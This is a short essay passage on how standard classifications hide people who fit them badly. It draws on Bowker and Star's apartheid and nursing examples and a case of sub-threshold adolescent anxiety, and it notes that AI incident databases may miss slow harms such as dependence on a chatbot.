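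### The costs of a standard category

In their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every standard category makes some things visible and hides others, and that much of the harm falls on the people it fits badly. Their most extreme case is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned everyone a race that affected where they could live and whom they could marry. Officials sometimes put members of one family in different groups.

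Bowker and Star also describe a classification of nurses' work. Nursing researchers listed tasks that hospital records had ignored, including emotional support, so that hospitals would recognise and pay for them. But once a task has a code, a manager can also count it, time it and cut it. Bowker and Star would keep standards, but they want the makers of a classification to record what they left out and why, so that others can reopen the decision.

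A threshold can hide people in the same way. McGorry and colleagues imagine a teenager called Robin, whose anxiety is too mild for any DSM diagnosis and who therefore can't get age-appropriate services. Robin gets worse, stops going to school and withdraws from friends and family. A record of diagnoses would show none of this. AIAAIC's incident repository tends to leave out slow harms, so it could similarly miss someone who gradually became dependent on a chatbot.
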